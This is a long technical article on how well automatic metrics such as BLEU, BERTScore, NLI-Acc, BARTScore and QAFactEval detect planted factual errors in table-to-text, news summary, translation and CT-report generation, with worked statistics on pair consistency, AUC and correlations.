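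At full contamination, 11.72% of the entities were in the table but not in the reference, and 2.11% were in neither. About 85% of the wrong entities were therefore intrinsic errors, meaning they came from the table, so the experiment reveals little about how the metrics respond to invented names.

The paper doesn't say which of R2D2's two replacement methods produced them, and this is harder to work out. A pure column swap, which works only with names in the table, should leave MM at 0.05 and RM at 5.80, but MM rose to 2.11 and RM fell to 5.24. That points towards the model-based method. The ordinarily trained T5 had a similar split, with mostly in-table errors (an MI of 24.90 and an MM of 3.73). But a column swap could produce the same pattern if the planting program matched names to cells more loosely than the scoring program did. The Assyrian table, for example, has the Akkadian spelling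 in the same cell as the king's name, so an exact match would fail.

Nan and colleagues acknowledge that they planted only wrong entities, and this limit matters in practice. On ToTTo, their training hardly changed which entities the system used, and human raters still found around 17% of its sentences unfaithful. Nan and colleagues suspect that these errors come from wrong relations, which their test of the metrics did not include.

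### NLI accuracy as a classifier

NLI-Acc fell by 50 points, more than three times as far as BLEU. It also had no head start, because it doesn't use the reference. Each sentence either passes or fails, so the scores for the clean and fully altered sets give the classifier's error rates directly:

| | Passes | Fails |
|---|---|---|
| 2,003 original references | 1,726 (86.2%) | 277 (13.8%) |
| 2,003 altered references | 725 (36.2%) | 1,278 (63.8%) |

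The classifier rejects about 14% of the references and accepts about 36% of the altered texts. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on the two kinds of text, is

$$\frac{86.2 + 63.8}{2} = 75.0\%,$$

where guessing would give 50%. This is the best evidence in the experiment that a metric responded to the facts, but it is far from reliable detection. Nan and colleagues cite the same two error rates as their reason for also using human raters.

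Chen and colleagues, who introduced NLI-Acc, had found it only 65% accurate on their LogicNLG dataset. People had written the false sentences by changing as few words as possible to reverse the logic, for example "more" to "less". Chen and colleagues still considered NLI-Acc useful for developing systems because it was stable across training runs and its trends agreed with human ratings.

R2D2 doesn't name the classifier it used for NLI-Acc, but it was probably Table-BERT, because the paper cites this work and TabFact for the metric. The 75% applies to that classifier, not to the approach in general. *FreshTab* (2025) describes two newer models, TAPAS and TAPEX, as the standard choices for LogicNLG.

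Some of the apparent mistakes may be faults in the test. Suppose that a share $q$ of the altered sentences are still true, and that the classifier accepts these as often as it accepts the originals. Its real miss rate $m$ then follows from

$$0.362 = 0.862\,q + (1-q)\,m.$$

If 10% of the altered sentences were still true, $m$ would be about 31% instead of 36%, and the balanced accuracy would be about 78%. The same formula applies to sentences that nobody managed to alter. Nan and colleagues write that they could falsify "most" of the references, but all five published values of NLI-Acc correspond to whole numbers of sentences out of 2,003. The fully altered set therefore probably contained all 2,003 sentences, and a few of them may be unaltered references.

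Assuming that 10% of swaps are accidentally true may be too pessimistic for wrong names. Wolff and Hulsebos had people check answers in which values had been swapped within a column, and 98.3% were wrong. At a rate of 1.7%, the miss rate would be 35%, almost the same as the published figure. However, their questions asked for a single value, so a swap was less likely to be accidentally true than in a full FeTaQA sentence.

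The original references can also be wrong. In the FeTaQA quality check, 4.4% of the faithfulness ratings were below 4 out of 5. If the same share of references is unfaithful, they account for at most about a third of the classifier's 277 rejections, and the classifier rejected at least about 10% of the faithful references.

The classifier accepted the original sentence and rejected its altered copy in between 50% and 64% of pairs. This happened in at least 1,001 pairs, because the number of passes fell by that many, and in at most 1,278, because only that many altered sentences failed. The paper reports only totals, and an exact figure would require the results for each sentence.

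The reliability of a single verdict depends on how common errors are. If half of a system's sentences are false, 82% of the sentences the classifier rejects are false. If only a tenth are false, this drops to 34%. The classifier would then be of some use for choosing which sentences a person should check, but it would reject too many true sentences to be used for deleting sentences automatically.

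For comparing systems, the error rates show how much NLI-Acc compresses differences. If a share $f$ of a system's sentences is faithful, the expected score is

$$\text{NLI-Acc} = 36.2 + 50.0\,f.$$

A system with no faithful sentences would score 36, and one that is always faithful would score 86. The 3.1-point gap between R2D2 training and ordinary training would correspond to 6.3 percentage points more faithful sentences. This conversion assumes that the classifier detects a system's own errors as often as planted names. The conversion would fail for answers that accurately report the wrong row, because the classifier does not use the question.

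## From average drops to detection: tests on news summaries

Unlike R2D2, which reports only totals, some tests on news summaries include results based on individual texts. In one, a metric ranked 92% of the pairs correctly but was not much better than guessing at recognising a false summary from its score alone.

### Three ways to count

Take four articles, each with a faithful summary and a copy of that summary with one error in it. Suppose that a metric gives them these scores:

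| Article | Faithful summary | Copy with one error |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 80 |
| B | 70 | 60 |
| C | 50 | 40 |
| D | 30 | 20 |
| Average | 60 | 50 |

The scores vary between articles for reasons unrelated to factual accuracy. For example, the summary of article A might reuse whole phrases from the article, while the summary of article D paraphrases everything.

Pair consistency is the share of pairs in which the faithful text scores higher than its own altered copy:

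$$\text{consistency} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}[s_i > s_i'].$$

Here it is 100%, because the error costs ten points every time.

ROC AUC compares each faithful text with every false text in the set, including those about other articles. A win counts as 1 and a tie as ½:

$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(\mathbb{1}[s_i > s_j'] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{1}[s_i = s_j']\right).$$

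The faithful summary of A beats all four false copies, B's beats three, C's beats two and D's beats one. That makes 10 wins in 16 comparisons, or 62.5%, where guessing would give 50%.

AUC is the relevant figure when someone must decide whether to trust a single summary. That decision requires a score threshold, and no threshold works well here. Flagging every text that scores below 55 catches two of the false copies but also flags two of the faithful summaries. The best thresholds, such as 65, classify only five of the eight texts correctly.

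The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve shows this trade-off at every threshold by plotting the share of false texts caught against the share of faithful texts wrongly flagged. AUC is the area under the curve. *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic* (Hanley and McNeil, 1982) explained to radiologists why this area equals the chance of correctly ranking a random pair with one member from each group. In its example, a reader rated CT scans of 58 healthy and 51 diseased patients from 1 (definitely normal) to 5 (definitely abnormal). The ratings put 89.3% of the 2,958 pairs of one healthy and one diseased patient in the right order, with ties counting half.

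The correlation with the error level uses only average scores. If a second error took another ten points off each summary in the toy set, the averages for zero, one and two errors would be 60, 50 and 40. These averages would have a Pearson correlation of −1.00 with the number of errors, but for the twelve individual scores the correlation would be only −0.34. Averaging removes the differences between articles that make a single false summary hard to recognise.

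### Five conditions for a factuality metric

Gabriel and colleagues used the correlation of averages as their main test. It belongs to a list of five conditions that they think any factuality metric should meet:

1. Boundedness: a summary's score lies between the score of a random summary from the same collection and the score of the reference.
2. Sensitivity: the score falls as the number of errors rises.
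3. Robustness: this holds for different types of factual error.
4. Generality: the other conditions hold in different domains.
5. Human correlation: the score agrees with people's judgements of factuality.

They took 500 pairs of a source and its reference summary from each of three collections: XSum (BBC stories with one-sentence summaries), CNN/DailyMail (news with longer summaries) and SAMSum (chat conversations written by linguists). They planted one to three errors per summary, with separate runs for entity errors and for other errors such as negated verbs. The metrics then compared each summary with its source. These are the XSum results for the non-entity errors:

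| Version | ROUGE-1 | BERTScore | FEQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10.61 | 83.76 | 27.87 |
| Level 1 | 10.76 | 83.56 | 26.94 |
| Level 2 | 10.86 | 83.38 | 26.55 |
| Level 3 | 10.92 | 83.26 | 26.06 |
| Random summary | 5.44 | 80.08 | 1.18 |
| Correlation with level | 0.98 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

FEQA generates questions from the summary, has a question-answering model answer them from the article, and checks whether the answers match the summary. Its score fell much further with entity errors than with other types of error, to 15.81 at level 3, probably because its questions are often about names. BERTScore fell to 83.21 with entity errors, about the same as with the other types.

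ROUGE-1 rose as the summaries became less accurate, probably because negating a verb adds words that a long article is likely to contain. A 20-word summary that shares 15 words with a 400-word article has a ROUGE-1 F-score of 2 × 15 / 420, or 7.1 out of 100. Inserting "not" raises this to 2 × 16 / 421, or 7.6, if the article contains "not". The same errors barely changed ROUGE-1 on CNN/DailyMail (14.33 for the originals, 14.38 at level 3) and lowered it from 26.55 to 25.58 on the chat summaries in SAMSum. Someone who had tested only SAMSum would have concluded that ROUGE-1 was sensitive to these errors.

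The levels are maximums, though, because the program couldn't always find a word to change. When it planted non-entity errors in the XSum summaries, it altered only 48% of them at level 1, and at level 3 it averaged 1.28 errors per summary instead of three. BERTScore's drop of 0.20 at level 1 is therefore about 0.4 points per altered summary. The test mixes the contamination level with the number of errors per text, so the shape of its curves is hard to interpret.

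### What three averages can prove

A correlation of −1.00 sounds conclusive, but it comes from three points. If the score doesn't rise at either step, the correlation is at least as strong as −0.87, however small the drop. Even a very strong correlation may not be statistically significant. With three points, the usual two-sided test reduces to

$$p = \frac{2}{\pi}\arccos|r|,$$

so $|r|$ must exceed about 0.997 for $p$ to be below 0.05. A correlation of −0.99 gives $p = 0.09$.

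Significance here depends on how closely a metric's average scores at the three error levels fit a straight line. With entity errors on XSum, ROUGE-1 fell by 0.16 points between levels 1 and 3, with $p = 0.03$. BLANC-Help, which measures how much a summary helps a language model fill in words missing from the article, fell by 0.43 points, with $p = 0.09$. ROUGE-1 looks better only because its three averages happened to lie closer to a line.

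The statistic also fails to separate good metrics from poor ones. Li, Li and colleagues (2022) repeated the test with nine metrics in *Just ClozE!*. On CNN/DailyMail, all 18 correlations with the error level (nine for entity errors and nine for other errors) were between −0.96 and −1.00. Yet the metrics differed greatly in how well they agreed with human judgements of individual summaries from real systems. Averaged over six datasets, that correlation was 0.15 for SummaQA, which uses the summary to answer questions about the article, and 0.55 for QAFactEval, which uses the article to answer questions about the summary.

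The boundedness test revealed a problem with the trained classifier FactCC that the correlations did not show. On XSum, FactCC's scores had strong correlations of −0.92 and −0.96 with the error level, but it gave random summaries a higher average score (23.7) than correct ones (22.4). A metric that scores summaries of the wrong article above correct ones is no use for checking facts, even if its scores fall when errors are planted.

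Correlating individual scores is more useful than correlating averages. Gharsallah and colleagues did this with 500 answers, five versions for each of 100 questions. Their correlations ranged from −0.62 to −0.87, with 95% confidence intervals no wider than 0.11, so the strongest and weakest metrics clearly differ.

### The check on real summaries

For their fifth condition, Gabriel and colleagues had the language model T5 write 250 summaries for XSum and 250 for SAMSum. Annotators marked the factual errors in each. A good metric should have a clearly negative correlation with the amount of error:

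| Metric | Planted errors, XSum (entity / other) | Real errors, XSum | Real errors, SAMSum |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEQA | −1.00 / −1.00 | 0.04 | −0.03 |
| BERTScore | −1.00 / −1.00 | −0.17 | 0.03 |
| SummaQA-F1 | −0.99 / −1.00 | −0.12 | −0.14 |
| ROUGE-1 | −1.00 / 0.98 | 0.07 | 0.01 |

FEQA tracked the planted errors almost perfectly but did not track the real ones. BERTScore had the strongest correlation on XSum, but at −0.17 it accounts for only about 3% of the variation in the amount of error, and it showed no correlation on SAMSum.

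The contrast is smaller than it looks, because the correlations in the planted-error columns are computed over three averages and those in the other columns over 250 individual summaries. In the toy set, switching from averages to individual texts was enough to weaken the correlation from −1.00 to −0.34. Unreliable labels weaken it further. Three annotators who marked the same 30 XSum summaries had an agreement of only 0.32 (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), and a single annotator labelled the remaining summaries.

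FEQA still looks weak despite these problems. With 250 summaries, the 95% confidence interval around its correlation of 0.04 runs from about −0.08 to 0.16, so any relationship with the annotators' labels is probably very weak. The positive results are also uncertain. Gabriel and colleagues calculated 20 correlations with real errors (ten metrics in two domains), and only two were significant at the 5% level: BERTScore on XSum and SummaQA-F1 on SAMSum. Chance alone would produce one significant result on average.

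Gabriel and colleagues conclude that planted errors are good at exposing weak metrics, since the metrics that failed the planted test, such as ROUGE-1, also failed on real summaries. But most of the metrics that passed did little better on real summaries than those that failed, so a failing result on the planted test is much more trustworthy than a passing one.

### Scoring minimal pairs

Ma and colleagues measured both pair consistency and AUC on 889 pairs, each consisting of a CNN/DailyMail summary and a copy in which a person had planted one error. They scored both versions against the article with twelve metrics. The table gives results for six of them on the 693 pairs from Task 1, in which the researchers had asked for a particular type of error. The last column estimates how many false summaries a metric would catch with a threshold that wrongly flags 10% of the faithful ones, assuming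 that the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width.

| Metric | Consistency (%) | AUC (%) | False summaries caught (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BARTScore | 91.9 | 60.1 | 18 |
| QAFactEval | 84.0 | 71.5 | 32 |
| BERTScore | 81.4 | 55.0 | 13 |
| ROUGE-2 | 67.2 | 53.2 | 12 |
| BLEU | 66.1 | 50.6 | 10 |
| Q² | 65.7 | 64.2 | 22 |

BARTScore is the probability that BART, a language model trained here to write summaries, assigns to a summary given the article. It had the highest consistency of the twelve metrics but only the fifth-highest AUC. Replacing a correct word with a wrong one nearly always makes a sentence less probable, so BARTScore usually scores a correct summary above the same summary with an error. But faithful summaries also differ in how predictable their wording is, so an accurate summary with unusual wording can easily score below a false one with conventional wording.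 If scores follow a bell curve, BARTScore's AUC of 60.1% means that one error lowers the score by only about 0.36 of the standard deviation between summaries, compared with 0.80 for QAFactEval.

QAFactEval generates questions about the summary's content and compares the answers with the article, so unusual wording probably affects it less. It had the highest AUC by a clear margin, and it did about as well on the 196 pairs in which people could plant any error (85.7% consistency and an AUC of 71.2%). But at the threshold in the table, it would miss about two-thirds of the false summaries.

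Q² also generates questions and answers, but uses an NLI model to compare the answers. It came second in AUC and second to last in consistency, almost the reverse of BARTScore. This may be because of ties. If none of its questions concerns the altered word, both versions of the summary can get the same score, which counts as a failure for consistency. Nearly all the comparisons in AUC are between summaries of different articles, which are less likely to tie.

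BLEU's AUC of 50.6% is no better than guessing, which may have more to do with its brevity penalty than with factual errors. Papineni and colleagues designed the penalty for candidates and references of similar length. If the program used the standard penalty, a 50-word summary of a 700-word article would have its score multiplied by $e^{1-700/50}$, or about 0.000002. For a 400-word article, the factor would be about 400 times larger. A false summary of a short article would therefore usually outscore a faithful summary of a long one. The penalty could also distort pair consistency, because adding one word to the 50-word summary of the longer article would raise the factor by about 32%.

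The 693 pairs come from only 100 articles, so these estimates are less precise than they would be with 693 independent pairs. BARTScore's 1.1-point lead over CoCo, the runner-up in consistency, was not statistically significant, but QAFactEval's lead over Q² in AUC was.

### Why intrinsic errors were harder

In Task 1, all twelve metrics had lower consistency on intrinsic errors than on extrinsic ones. BLEU got 76.2% of the extrinsic pairs right but only 51.5% of the intrinsic pairs, about the same as guessing. The gap was smaller for BERTScore, which got 85.9% of the extrinsic pairs and 77.3% of the intrinsic pairs right.

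Both metrics compare the summary with the article, so a wrong word still counts as a match if the article contains it. In one example that Gabriel and colleagues gave their annotators, the correct summary describes an exhibition at "the UN headquarters in New York", and the false one places it at "the New York headquarters in the UN". The words are the same apart from an extra "the", so ROUGE-1 hardly changes. ROUGE-2 can change more, because the new word order may break up pairs of words that also occur in the article. An invented name, by contrast, usually doesn't match anything in the article.

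Metrics that depend more on how the words fit together lost less accuracy on intrinsic pairs. BARTScore ordered 92.3% of the intrinsic pairs and 93.3% of the extrinsic pairs correctly, and QAFactEval ordered 84.7% and 88.1% correctly. If a summary names the wrong buyer of a company, a question about who bought it can reveal the mistake even when the article mentions both firms.

### Matching the statistic to the use

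A metric with a low AUC can still be useful for ranking systems, because averaging over many texts reduces the noise. Suppose two systems write equally well, but one makes a factual error in 20% of its summaries and the other in 10%. BARTScore drops by 0.36 standard deviations per error, so the systems' average scores would differ by 0.036 standard deviations. If the scores were independent, the expected difference would just reach statistical significance with about 5,900 summaries from each system. For QAFactEval, about 1,200 would be enough. Having both systems summarise the same articles would usually reduce these numbers.

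For this use, the statistic to report is the average drop per error with its confidence interval, next to the drop from a harmless rewording. The correlation with the error level only adds evidence that the score moves in the right direction. Real systems also differ in style, and a larger test set doesn't remove that difference. In the R2D2 experiment, ordinary differences in wording changed BLEU far more than a wrong name in every sentence did.

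A metric that ranks systems reliably may still be unreliable on single texts. *On conducting better validation studies of automatic metrics in natural language generation* (2019) notes that BLEU's correlation with human ratings was above 0.9 for systems that translate into English but below 0.5 for individual sentences.

Pair consistency is the better guide for choosing between two drafts from the same source. Translation researchers have a similar statistic for comparing metrics with human ratings. *Ties Matter* (2023) describes calculating a metric's correlation with those ratings separately for the translations of each source sentence and then averaging the results, so that differences between easy and hard sentences don't affect the score.

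Choosing the faithful draft is harder with real drafts than with minimal pairs, because real drafts differ in more than one fact. Each difference in phrasing adds noise to the comparison, so a metric's success rate on real drafts will probably fall between its consistency and its AUC, which for BARTScore means between 60% and 92%. Testing pairs in which the faithful draft is a free paraphrase would narrow that range.

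Ties also need a rule. Ramprasad and Wallace found that GPT-4o-mini scored an unsupported summary above a supported one in only 0.2% of cases when the source agreed with well-known facts. But some of the other 99.8% may have been ties, which don't show which summary is supported. In *Beyond Correlation*, Perrella, Proietti and colleagues (2024) use a method that suits this purpose. They take all the translations tied for a metric's top score and calculate the proportion that people also ranked best.

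AUC is the right statistic for comparing how well metrics flag single texts, so *TRUE* recommends it over correlations between systems. Stretching or shifting a metric's scale can't improve its AUC, because the texts stay in the same order. Ma and colleagues suggest calibrating metrics like BARTScore to widen the gap between faithful and unfaithful summaries, but this would help only if the adjustment differed from text to text, for example by accounting for how predictable the wording is.

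AUC averages over all thresholds, but a user has to pick one. Perrella and colleagues therefore report precision (the share of accepted translations that are good) and recall (the share of good translations that the metric accepts) at a fixed threshold. They give precision more weight because accepting a bad translation does more damage than rejecting a good one. They tune the threshold on the test data to find the best result the metric could achieve, and on separate data to estimate what a user can expect in practice.

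## How the result depends on the kind of error

Errors other than a wrong name can change different words, or a different number of words, and a metric that responds to one kind of error may miss another. The table compares five edited versions of the Sargon reference with the original sentence. ROUGE-1 scores are F-scores.

| Edit | Faithful? | BLEU | ROUGE-1 | Reference coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
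| "Puzur-Ashur II" becomes "Erishum I" | no | 88.2 | 92.0 | 67 |
| "appears" becomes "never appears" | no | 89.4 | 98.0 | 100 |
| Ikunum and Puzur-Ashur II change places | no | 83.6 | 100 | 100 |
| "appears as" becomes "was both" | yes | 84.7 | 92.0 | 100 |
| The sentence stops after "Ikunum" | yes, but incomplete | 53.9 | 78.0 | 67 |

Adding "never" reverses the meaning but lowers BLEU less than the wrong name does, because it inserts one word instead of replacing two. Swapping the two kings leaves ROUGE-1 perfect, and the entity count cannot detect the swap either. The shortened sentence contains nothing false, but its BLEU is almost 30 points lower than that of any other version.

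Tests on news gave similar results. ROUGE-1 scores rose when Gabriel and colleagues planted non-entity errors in BBC summaries, and all the metrics that Ma and colleagues tested were worse at detecting intrinsic errors than extrinsic ones.

### The drop that people would expect

In *Perturbation CheckLists for Evaluating NLG Evaluation Metrics* (2021), Sai, Dixit and colleagues tested 25 metrics on six text-generation tasks. They wrote 34 templates, each of which damages a reference in one respect, such as fluency or coverage. For data-to-text generation, the templates insert wrong names and numbers, negate statements, replace general words with more specific ones, drop or repeat phrases, and add random text. Testing each criterion separately makes sense because human scores for fluency and for coverage of the data hardly correlate in this task, so a single overall score would hide a weakness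 in one of them.

Fifteen annotators said how far they would lower their own score for each kind of damage, on a scale from 0 to 10. For a reference $p$ and its damaged copy $\hat{p}$, the result for metric $m$ is

$$s(m) = \bigl(h(\hat{p}) - h(p)\bigr) - \bigl(f_m(\hat{p}) - f_m(p)\bigr),$$

where $h$ is the human score and $f_m$ the metric's score. Zero means that the metric falls exactly as far as people think it should. Suppose people would take 6 points out of 10 off the Sargon sentence for the wrong king. With both scores on a scale from 0 to 1, BLEU's gap is −0.6 − (−0.118) = −0.48, so BLEU reacts too little. For the harmless "was both", the human drop is zero and the gap is +0.15, so BLEU reacts too much. Some of the templates are harmless edits of this kind, on which a good metric's score should not drop.

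The formula measures agreement about severity rather than detection, so a classifier can find an error and still have a large gap. If it correctly rejects the false sentence, its score falls from 1 to 0 and its gap is −0.6 + 1 = +0.4, nearly as large as BLEU's.

The result also depends on each metric's scale. Leiter, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues (2022) note in *Towards Explainable Evaluation Metrics for Natural Language Generation* that scores from a metric with a narrow range, such as BERTScore before rescaling, change only slightly however severe the error. Sai and colleagues normalise all the scores to reduce this problem.

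The metrics' scores often differed from people's judgments of how much the errors mattered. BERTScore, BLEURT (a model trained to predict human ratings) and MoverScore (which, like BERTScore, compares word vectors) all had trouble with negation and antonyms. A likely reason is that opposites get similar vectors, as the names of two kings do. No metric did best on every kind of error. For example, MoverScore responded better than BERTScore to jumbled words.

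The drawback of this approach is the work of writing templates and collecting ratings. Leiter and colleagues tried to automate the search with three existing programs. Each makes small changes to a text, intended to preserve its meaning, until a model's output changes. People who checked a sample of the successful edits to translations judged that only about 9% left the translation as accurate as before. One program changed "several hours a day" to "several calendar a dag". A metric should lower its score for such an edit, so these programs could not replace hand-written templates.

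### Negation in longer texts

In *Pre-trained language models evaluating themselves*, Koch, Aßenmacher and Heumann (2022) negated sentences in CNN/DailyMail news texts and compared the results with the originals. BLEU, BERTScore and MoverScore averaged between 0.81 and 0.86. The trained metrics BLEURT and NUBIA averaged 0.77 and 0.65. Koch and colleagues had expected scores to drop sharply and consider none of these adequate.

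BLEU's result is close to the 84.4 out of 100 it gave R2D2's wrong names, as expected from a string metric. The evidence against the other metrics is less clear. The negation program was experimental and may have negated only part of a long sentence, and nobody asked people how far the scores should have fallen. NUBIA's average comes from only 50 texts, compared with 2,000 for most of the others.

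NUBIA responded more strongly to negation than the other metrics did, but it was poor at detecting cruder errors. As the team randomly deleted more words, its score fell to 0.24, then rose to 0.36 when only a few words were left. With all the words shuffled, NUBIA and BLEURT both stayed above 0.4, while BLEU fell almost to zero. Someone choosing a metric from the negation results alone would pick one whose score can rise as a text loses more words.

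### A steady fall is a weak requirement

He and colleagues tested 18 kinds of damage, ten aimed mainly at fluency and eight at consistency. In the translation and summary tests, they used their two-reference design. To put different kinds of damage on one scale, they define a noise ratio:

$$\text{noise ratio} = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{h\in H}\frac{\text{Lev}(h',h)}{\text{len}(h)}$$

$H$ is the set of original texts, $h'$ is the damaged version of $h$, and Lev is the Levenshtein distance, which counts edits as TER does but does not allow moves. Counted in tokens, the wrong-king error gives a ratio of 2/25, or 8%, and the "never" error gives 4%. Swapping the two kings takes four edits, but He and colleagues halve the ratio for swaps, so the result is also 8%.

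A metric passes if its score falls at every step as the noise ratio rises. He et al. call the ratio a crude proxy, and it is especially crude for faithfulness, because deleting "the" raises it as much as deleting "not".

The rule also does not measure how far the score falls. Two metrics based on a text's predictability passed the test that cuts off the end of Wikipedia passages, although their scores hardly moved. The team's catalogue of failures does not include negation either, although Sai and colleagues and Koch and colleagues both found it to be a serious weakness. These findings are compatible because the test negates a growing share of the sentences, so a metric will pass if its score drops slightly with each added "not".

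Failures under such a lenient rule are therefore more informative. In one test, a language model replaced random words in translations without seeing the source. "Greens and SPD blamed the State government for shared responsibility" became "Greens and others blamed the federal government for its failure". COMET-QE, a metric that uses no reference translation, raised its score by 18.6%. It was the only metric to fail any test on this set of German-to-English translations.

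The team also wrote a program that searched for edits BERTScore would not penalise. In one translation, changing "seven coworkers" to "eight coworkers" raised the BERTScore by 0.28%. But when the team turned such edits into general rules and applied them to the whole dataset, the effect disappeared. BERTScore can fail to penalise a wrong number, but these examples do not show that it usually does.

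### When the end is missing

Cutting text off the end caused more failures than any other damage. Scores from variants of BERTScore, BARTScore, ROUGE, COMET, PRISM, UniEval and MAUVE did not fall steadily as more text was cut, each on at least one dataset. BERTScore failed because its F-score combines precision and recall. As the summary gets shorter, recall falls because less of the reference has a good match, but precision rises, so the F-score can stay the same or go up.

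Suppose a summary has three sentences of ten tokens each, and the average best matches of their tokens are 0.70, 0.50 and 0.45. Precision is then 0.55. If recall is also 0.55, so is the F-score. Deleting the last sentence raises precision to 0.60. If it lowers recall to 0.51, then

$$F = \frac{2\times 0.60\times 0.51}{0.60+0.51} \approx 0.551,$$

and a third of the summary has disappeared at no cost.

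This happens only if the end of the summary matches the reference less well than the beginning does. He and colleagues think this is common in news, where different people's summaries of an article are likely to agree more at the start. It cannot happen when the experimenter compares a text with itself, because precision is already perfect. Every metric passed the same test on the German-to-English translations, probably because the two human versions differed by only a few tokens.

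The team recommends that users report precision, recall and the F-score together, or give recall more weight. This works well for measuring overall quality, but scores in a faithfulness test should be interpreted differently. If a text is cut between sentences, what remains is usually as faithful as before, so an unchanged score is correct. The test should therefore treat missing facts and false facts as separate conditions, each with its own expected result.

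### The order of sentences and the place of the error

Swapping whole sentences keeps nearly all the wording intact but can change the facts. In "Erishum I reigned for 38 years. Ikunum succeeded him. He reigned for 7 years", swapping the last two sentences attributes the 7-year reign to Erishum.

In the tests by He and colleagues, the recall version of BARTScore failed on summaries with reordered sentences. ROUGE-2 fell only slightly, because reordering changes only the word pairs that span two sentences. MAUVE failed on Wikipedia passages when it used vectors from GPT-2 or RoBERTa, but passed with vectors from ELECTRA. ELECTRA is trained to detect words that another model has replaced, which may make it more sensitive to errors.

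MAUVE's choice of model also determines where in a text it can detect damage. The team replaced ten consecutive tokens with random ones in passages of about 256 tokens:

| Position of the damage | Change in MAUVE, GPT-2 | Change in MAUVE, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Start | −1.3% | −96.1% |
| Middle | −6.5% | −89.7% |
| End | −99.4% | −96.3% |

MAUVE represents each passage by the vector of its last token, and GPT-2 attends most to the words just before the one it is processing. An experimenter who planted every error near the end of the text, where R2D2's program tends to put them, would therefore have rated the GPT-2 version of MAUVE as highly sensitive.

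### BLEU's clean record

BLEU passed all of He and colleagues' translation tests, though they point out that it agrees less with human ratings than metrics based on language models do. Both results are plausible. The tests check whether damaging a good translation lowers its score, and the damage usually removes some words that the translation shares with the reference. Human raters also reward good translations that use different words from the reference, which BLEU handles poorly.

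BLEU does worse when the damaged texts also vary in wording. On the graded rewrites in *LLM as a Meta-Judge*, BLEU's scores for individual texts had a low or negative correlation with quality, and the correlation got weaker as BLEU used longer n-grams. chrF was much more reliable. It compares sequences of characters instead of words, so it gives partial credit when two words differ only in their endings.

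### Missing, extra and incorrect facts

Structured data lets evaluators count each kind of error separately. *XQDT* (Efimov-Zhang, Song and Gardent, 2026) uses triples, such as (Marie Curie, birth place, Warsaw). In its example, a text expresses three of five triples correctly, gives Curie's birthplace as Krakow, omits the year of her death, and adds two facts that are not in the data. Precision is 3/6 because the text states six facts, and recall is 3/5 because the data contain five. A missing fact lowers only recall, an extra one lowers only precision, and an incorrect one lowers both.

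To plant incorrect facts, they change the data and leave the text alone. For the Sargon sentence, this would mean changing "Son of Ikunum" in the table to "Son of Erishum I". The sentence is now false, but its grammar and wording are unchanged, so clumsy writing cannot explain a change in a metric's score. They also swap the subject and object of a triple to create the kind of reversed relationship that R2D2 left out, skipping relations such as "sibling" where the order makes no difference. The method works only for metrics that use the data, so BLEU and BERTScore would give the same score before and after.

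Changing the data does not guarantee that each example contains the intended error and no others. In a manual check of 180 examples, the intended error was valid in 169, but 26 contained another, unlabeled error.

Some kinds of error were also harder to find than others. Efimov-Zhang and colleagues prompted the language model GPT-5.1 to label the errors, and it had an F-score of 81.7 out of 100 for missing facts, 78.1 for incorrect facts and only 18.0 for extra facts. Smaller models trained for the task reached about 97 for missing and incorrect facts but no more than 82 for extra ones. To label a missing or incorrect fact, a model only has to mark a triple that is already in the data. For an extra fact, it has to write the triple itself, and that triple has to match the expected one. GPT-5.1's low score for extra facts may therefore come partly from describing the right fact in different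 words.

### Left, right and "no" in CT reports

Small errors matter most in texts like medical reports, where writing "left" instead of "right" can lead a surgeon to operate on the wrong lung. Sharma and colleagues had a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, plant one, two or several errors in reports on chest CT scans. They then scored each altered report against its original using eight metrics, four of them designed for medical use.

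BERTScore changed least, falling by about 0.02 when the text contained several errors. Averaging over tokens is enough to explain such a small drop, as it is for R2D2's wrong names.

Two of the medical metrics, GREEN and F1-RadGraph, fell much further. GREEN uses a language model trained to list the errors in a report, and F1-RadGraph compares the medical findings and relations it extracts from each report.

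| Change in score | One error | Two errors | Several errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GREEN | −0.081 | −0.128 | −0.605 |
| F1-RadGraph | −0.089 | −0.165 | −0.397 |

F1-RadGraph was slightly more sensitive than GREEN to one or two errors, but GREEN was more sensitive to several. The jump at the last level, "several" errors, is hard to interpret because the number is not fixed.

Most of the planted errors involved the wrong side of the body or a negation, and nobody independently checked them. If the model had failed to plant an error in a third of the one-error reports, GREEN's score would have dropped by 0.12 per actual error instead of 0.08. The ranking of the metrics is more reliable than the size of the drops because all eight metrics scored the same reports.

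In a second test, the same model reworded reports that seven AI systems had written, and the team compared the scores before and after. BLEU, ROUGE, METEOR and BERTScore fell by between 1% and 49%, depending on the metric and the system. F1-RadGraph changed by between −42% and +69%, so it is sensitive to errors but also highly sensitive to wording. The most stable metrics were GREEN and CRG, the latter of which checks which abnormalities a report mentions as present or absent. These changes cannot be compared directly with the drops for planted errors, because the rewording test used system output and the error test used the original reports.

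A metric's stability under rewording did not ensure that it agreed with experts. For each of the seven systems, Sharma and colleagues selected the 25 reports on which the metrics disagreed most, and had clinical experts rate all 175. GREEN had a Spearman correlation of 0.70 with the ratings and F1-RadGraph 0.53, while the string metrics and BERTScore ranged from 0.26 to 0.35. CRG, which relies on a list of abnormalities, had a negative correlation. Rewording a report doesn't change that list, but moving a nodule from the left lung to the right can also leave it unchanged.

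If the 175 cases were independent, the 95% confidence interval for GREEN would be about 0.61 to 0.77, clearly above the string metrics. But the correlations apply to unusually contentious reports and would probably differ in an ordinary sample.

### Kinds of error and families of metric

The table below combines these results with those from the earlier experiments. "Expected" marks a result that follows from how the metric works but was not tested in these experiments. The table omits PARENT because it has results for only one kind of planted error, R2D2's wrong names. For FeTaQA, reversed relationships would be the most useful kind of error to add to the test, since entity scores cannot detect them and the column swap never produces them.

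| Kind of error | String metrics | BERTScore | Entity scores | NLI-Acc |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong name, mostly from the table | BLEU fell 15.6 points | Fell 2.3 points | Coverage fell 14.3 points | Fell 50 points |
| Error using material from outside the source | BLEU ranked 76% of pairs correctly | Ranked 86% of pairs correctly | Expected: more entities in neither text | No evidence |
| Wrong number | No evidence | Fell by 4% of the distance to an empty text | Expected: coverage falls | No evidence |
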